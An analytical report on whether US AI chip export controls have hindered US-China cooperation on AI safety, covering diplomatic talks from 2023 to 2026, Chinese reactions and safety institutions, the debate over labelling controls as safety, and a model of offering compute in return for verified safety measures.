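In autumn 2023 China objected to US chip controls and cooperated on AI safety within a month. The United States announced tighter controls on 17 October. A day later President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. On 1 November China signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Two weeks later Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in California to hold government talks on AI.

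Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. China's foreign ministry reported afterwards that its delegation had protested US restrictions on Chinese AI. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing written before the September 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

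The Geneva talks lapsed after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Asia Society's explanation, which does not involve chip controls, is that both governments had staffed the talks with diplomats and security officials who had neither technical knowledge of advanced models nor authority over them.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and the United States proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents that could threaten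 national security.

Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They signed no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

Chip controls and safety cooperation overlapped most closely in November. BIS issued its rule on rented chips on 16 November, and the rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

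| US measure | Next official step on AI safety | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| First AI chip controls, October 2022 | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 13 months |
| Tighter thresholds, 17 October 2023 | Bletchley declaration, 1 November 2023 | 15 days |
| Controls on memory chips and equipment, 2 December 2024 | Agreement on a new dialogue, May 2026 | 17 months |
| Blacklist extended to subsidiaries, 29 September 2025 | Agreement on a new dialogue, May 2026 | 7 months |
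| Guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad, 31 May 2026 | Talks in New York, 20 September 2026 | 16 weeks |
| Rule on rented chips, 16 November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | 3 days |

The gaps follow US politics and the timing of summits more closely than the severity of the controls. But officials arrange summits months ahead, so a planned meeting can still take place after a rule that would have discouraged them from arranging a new one. The table also leaves out steps that officials considered and dropped.

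### What Chinese officials linked to the controls

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Neither statement mentioned the AI safety talks. At the Shenzhen meeting two days later, Xi asked the United States to work with China on AI risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

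China has retaliated against earlier controls through trade. A day after the December 2024 rule, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, linked that escalation to the US decision of 29 September, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*.

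China has broken off talks on reducing shared dangers because of disputes over Taiwan. It suspended climate talks and several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited the island, and halted nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over US weapons sales to Taiwan. But there is no publicly reported case of China cancelling a step on AI safety and citing chip controls as the reason.

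China may have kept talking partly because of the controls. The new dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, and Bessent and He lead both. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also placed the September exchange within consultations on the economy and trade. A government that wants its companies taken off a blacklist has a reason to attend, whatever it thinks of the other side. The link to trade also means that a breakdown over tariffs could disrupt the safety talks.

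The steps so far require little of either country. Public statements don't explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need to trust each other before setting up a warning channel. Hostility would matter more for a demanding step, such as letting foreign inspectors into data centres, and neither government has tried one.

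### Whether the controls or the wider rivalry raised hostility

The controls have given China a grievance. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues heard that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main complaint about the United States. Chinese participants were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. Other US reversals could explain that doubt just as well, since a change of president had already ended one set of AI talks.

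Official statements are little help in measuring the effect. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and resolute opposition", according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), and used almost the same words about chips a month later. If the ministry responds the same way to losing a software contract and to losing compute, we can't tell from its statements which made Beijing more hostile.

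The rivalry also began before the first AI chip controls. Kristy Loke, a co-author of Graylin's who studies China's AI governance, dates US containment of Chinese technology to 2018, when the Trump administration sanctioned the telecommunications company ZTE. Within weeks, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". But those sanctions cut ZTE off from American chips and other parts, so this example also suggests that losing chips can harden Chinese policy.

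Rivalry probably produced both the controls and much of the hostility, and the controls then made relations somewhat worse. The evidence that they reduced trust and led to trade retaliation is much stronger than the evidence that they increased enmity in the sense used in the race models. China's complaints concern commercial rights and supply chains, and Xi still describes loss of control over AI as a danger to both countries. But leaders who privately feared an American victory more than a disaster might say the same things in public.

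American reluctance has also limited cooperation. When Trump agreed to the warning channel in September, he said he didn't want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on a speech by Bessent. China's enthusiasm for joint rules makes sense, since the country that is behind loses less if both slow down. Beijing has objected to measures that would stop it from catching up.

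### Chinese safety institutions under the controls

China built most of its AI safety institutions while the controls were in force. In September 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, published a year later, introduces risk grades and covers loss of human control and the use of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In February 2025 leading universities and institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, and researchers set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. That July the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models.

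Asia Society finds that none of these bodies has both the skill to test advanced models and the power to act on the results. The association is a network, and its members do any testing that takes place. The United States has a similar gap, because CAISI has the expertise but cannot block a model's release.

The two analysts who discussed safety in Shanghai disagreed about how much official thinking has changed. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and saw growing attention to loss of control. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators still care mostly about political content. He expects proposals about the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists to do better than proposals about loss of control.

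The growth of these institutions is evidence against the idea that chip controls stop Chinese safety work, but the institutions might have grown faster or worked more closely with foreign ones without the controls. Blacklisting has done more direct damage. In 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the safety association, on its export blacklist. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that this would make joint work on AI risks harder, and Asia Society thinks it would make it awkward for the academy to take part in official talks.

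China has meanwhile set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. It focuses on giving developing countries training and access to AI. Graylin thinks China intends the organisation to compete with the United Nations' work on AI, but that its programme would complement that work.

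Unofficial contact has continued throughout the period of chip controls. Hass and Edelman's *From Geneva* (2026) draws on seven years of a private US-Chinese dialogue on AI and security, so the dialogue began before the controls. Xiao Qian, a Chinese expert at Tsinghua University, opposes technology restrictions but still wants safety talks. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao warns that barriers in the name of national security could stifle AI development. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) describes safety as one of the few areas where the two countries can still work together.

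### The argument over calling chip controls "AI safety"

Some people who work on AI risk worry less about the controls than about how Americans justify them. In the post *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*, Zilan Qian argues that the label damages safety work in China. If "AI safety" includes keeping chips from Chinese companies, Chinese researchers and officials have reason to suspect every proposal described that way. Qian describes American researchers who assumed that a Chinese colleague would want to help with research on export controls.

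A reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, accepts that such assumptions are foolish but defends the label. It argues that dangerous AI becomes less likely if fewer actors can build it, and that chip controls reduce their number. It expects people in the countries that lose out to object to the choice of who remains, but argues that their objection doesn't change the effect on risk.

The post points out that different organisations can handle chip controls and safety cooperation. RAND and the US government work on controls, while METR and Concordia AI discuss safety frameworks with Chinese developers, and some of that work has succeeded since the controls began. The post ranks containment with engagement first, containment alone second and engagement alone last. It compares the combined approach to nuclear policy, in which governments try to stop the spread of weapons while sharing advice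 on power station safety.

Private groups can distance themselves from the chip controls more easily than governments can. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issues the controls, and Asia Society reports that US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety experts. The nuclear comparison also omits what countries gained under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, whereas the US offers Chinese developers nothing under its chip controls in return for good behaviour.

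Anthropic makes perhaps the best-known case that tighter chip controls are good for safety. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most powerful models would soon need millions of chips, and that well-enforced controls would determine whether China could build them too. Anthropic also argues that a secure lead would let US developers slow down without being overtaken. In a September 2026 essay calling for such a slowdown, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world.

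This case depends on the leader using its time well, and it invites the suspicion that Qian describes. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" wish to widen the gap as the main problem. An argument for safety that starts from a permanent American lead is unlikely to persuade people in China, though it could still be correct about the risk.

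Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has "mixed feelings" about whether the controls were wise but opposes reversing them. She argues that they have already alerted China that chips are a strategic technology, and that lifting them wouldn't undo that, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip* (2025). China bought few of Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington allowed their sale, which seems to support her point. Her argument supports keeping existing controls better than adding new ones, because a new control can cause a new reaction.

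### Chip controls as a bargaining tool

Some supporters of the controls hope to trade them for a joint pause. They reason that China will agree to stop racing only if it expects to lose, so the United States should give up its advantage in chips only as part of an agreement. But a leader far enough ahead may no longer want the agreement, as happened in Stafford and Trager's model.

Critics doubt that the controls give the United States much to trade. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have weakened the controls, and that success in AI depends increasingly on wide adoption. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives behind China's AI programme, because dependence on foreign technology drives the programme.

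China's government and its developers seem to value US chips differently. Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chips. But Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips despite restrictions from both governments. Moonshot's expected delays also suggest that Chinese developers still need US chips. An offer of compute might therefore influence how a company tests its models more than Beijing's position on a treaty.

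### Compute in return for verified safety measures

Making a developer's access to chips depend on its safety practices gives it a reason to be careful. A permanent ban and unrestricted sales do not, because in both cases the developer's conduct has no effect on whether it gets chips.

The difference can be written as a simple rule. Suppose safety measures cost a developer *c* and are worth *b* to it even without a reward. Extra compute is worth *v*. A careful developer passes the inspection with probability *q*, a careless one with probability *f*, and the developer thinks there is a probability *t* that the supplier will keep its promise. It then takes the measures if

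b + t(q − f)v > c

With invented values of 2 for *b*, 5 for *c* and 10 for *v*, a developer under permanent denial does not take the safety measures, because 2 is less than 5. If *q* is 0.9, *f* is 0.3 and the developer fully trusts the promise, the left side rises to 8 and it takes them. It no longer does so if its trust falls to 0.5 or below, or if inspections pass careless developers 70 percent of the time. If Beijing forbids the company to accept the compute, *v* is zero and the offer has no effect.

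Offering compute in exchange for safety measures can also backfire. A developer that expects a reward for improvements may hold back measures it would otherwise have taken, so the reward should depend on meeting a fixed standard. The extra compute also makes the developer more capable. If this doubles the chance that the developer builds a dangerous system, the safety measures must cut the danger of that system by more than half to reduce the overall risk.

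Governments could offer compute in several forms:

- Chips are the most valuable to the buyer but the hardest to take back. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that exported chips stay in authorised places, which would help to detect resale but not to judge how the owner uses them.
- Rented computing time is easy to cut off. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes banning all chip sales to China while giving its companies broad access to cloud computing, with checks for dangerous work. The author admits that China would probably find this condescending.
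- Removal from a blacklist costs the United States little at first and is reversible. Graylin suggests trying it with a few less sensitive companies, on conditions. Sceptics reply that it gives China real capability in exchange for goodwill. Graylin's answer is that the test should be whether a deal gives each side something new to verify, as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did for the American and Soviet navies.

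Companies' responses to US blacklists already depend on whether they expect to be removed. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against their designations, so they might take steps to have them lifted. Huawei has accepted its designation as permanent, according to Graylin, and Chinese participants in Shanghai did not ask for its removal.

Reports of the three summits in 2026 mention no offer of chips in return for safety measures. The H200 sales came with a commercial condition, a 25 percent tariff. The nearest precedent is a deal in the United Arab Emirates, where the AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The deal shows that a company will change suppliers to keep access to American technology, but it concerned ties to China, not the testing of models, and the Emirates, unlike China, are a US partner.

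The November rule moved away from conditional access by restricting the rented computing time that would be easiest to supervise. Data centres can still apply for licences to serve Chinese companies, which leaves room for a safety condition. BIS could ask for test results before granting a licence, and CAISI, in the same department, could check them. Bessent said in November that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, which could provide a common standard. But Graylin doubts that Washington has the officials to run such an arrangement or the political support to keep it going.
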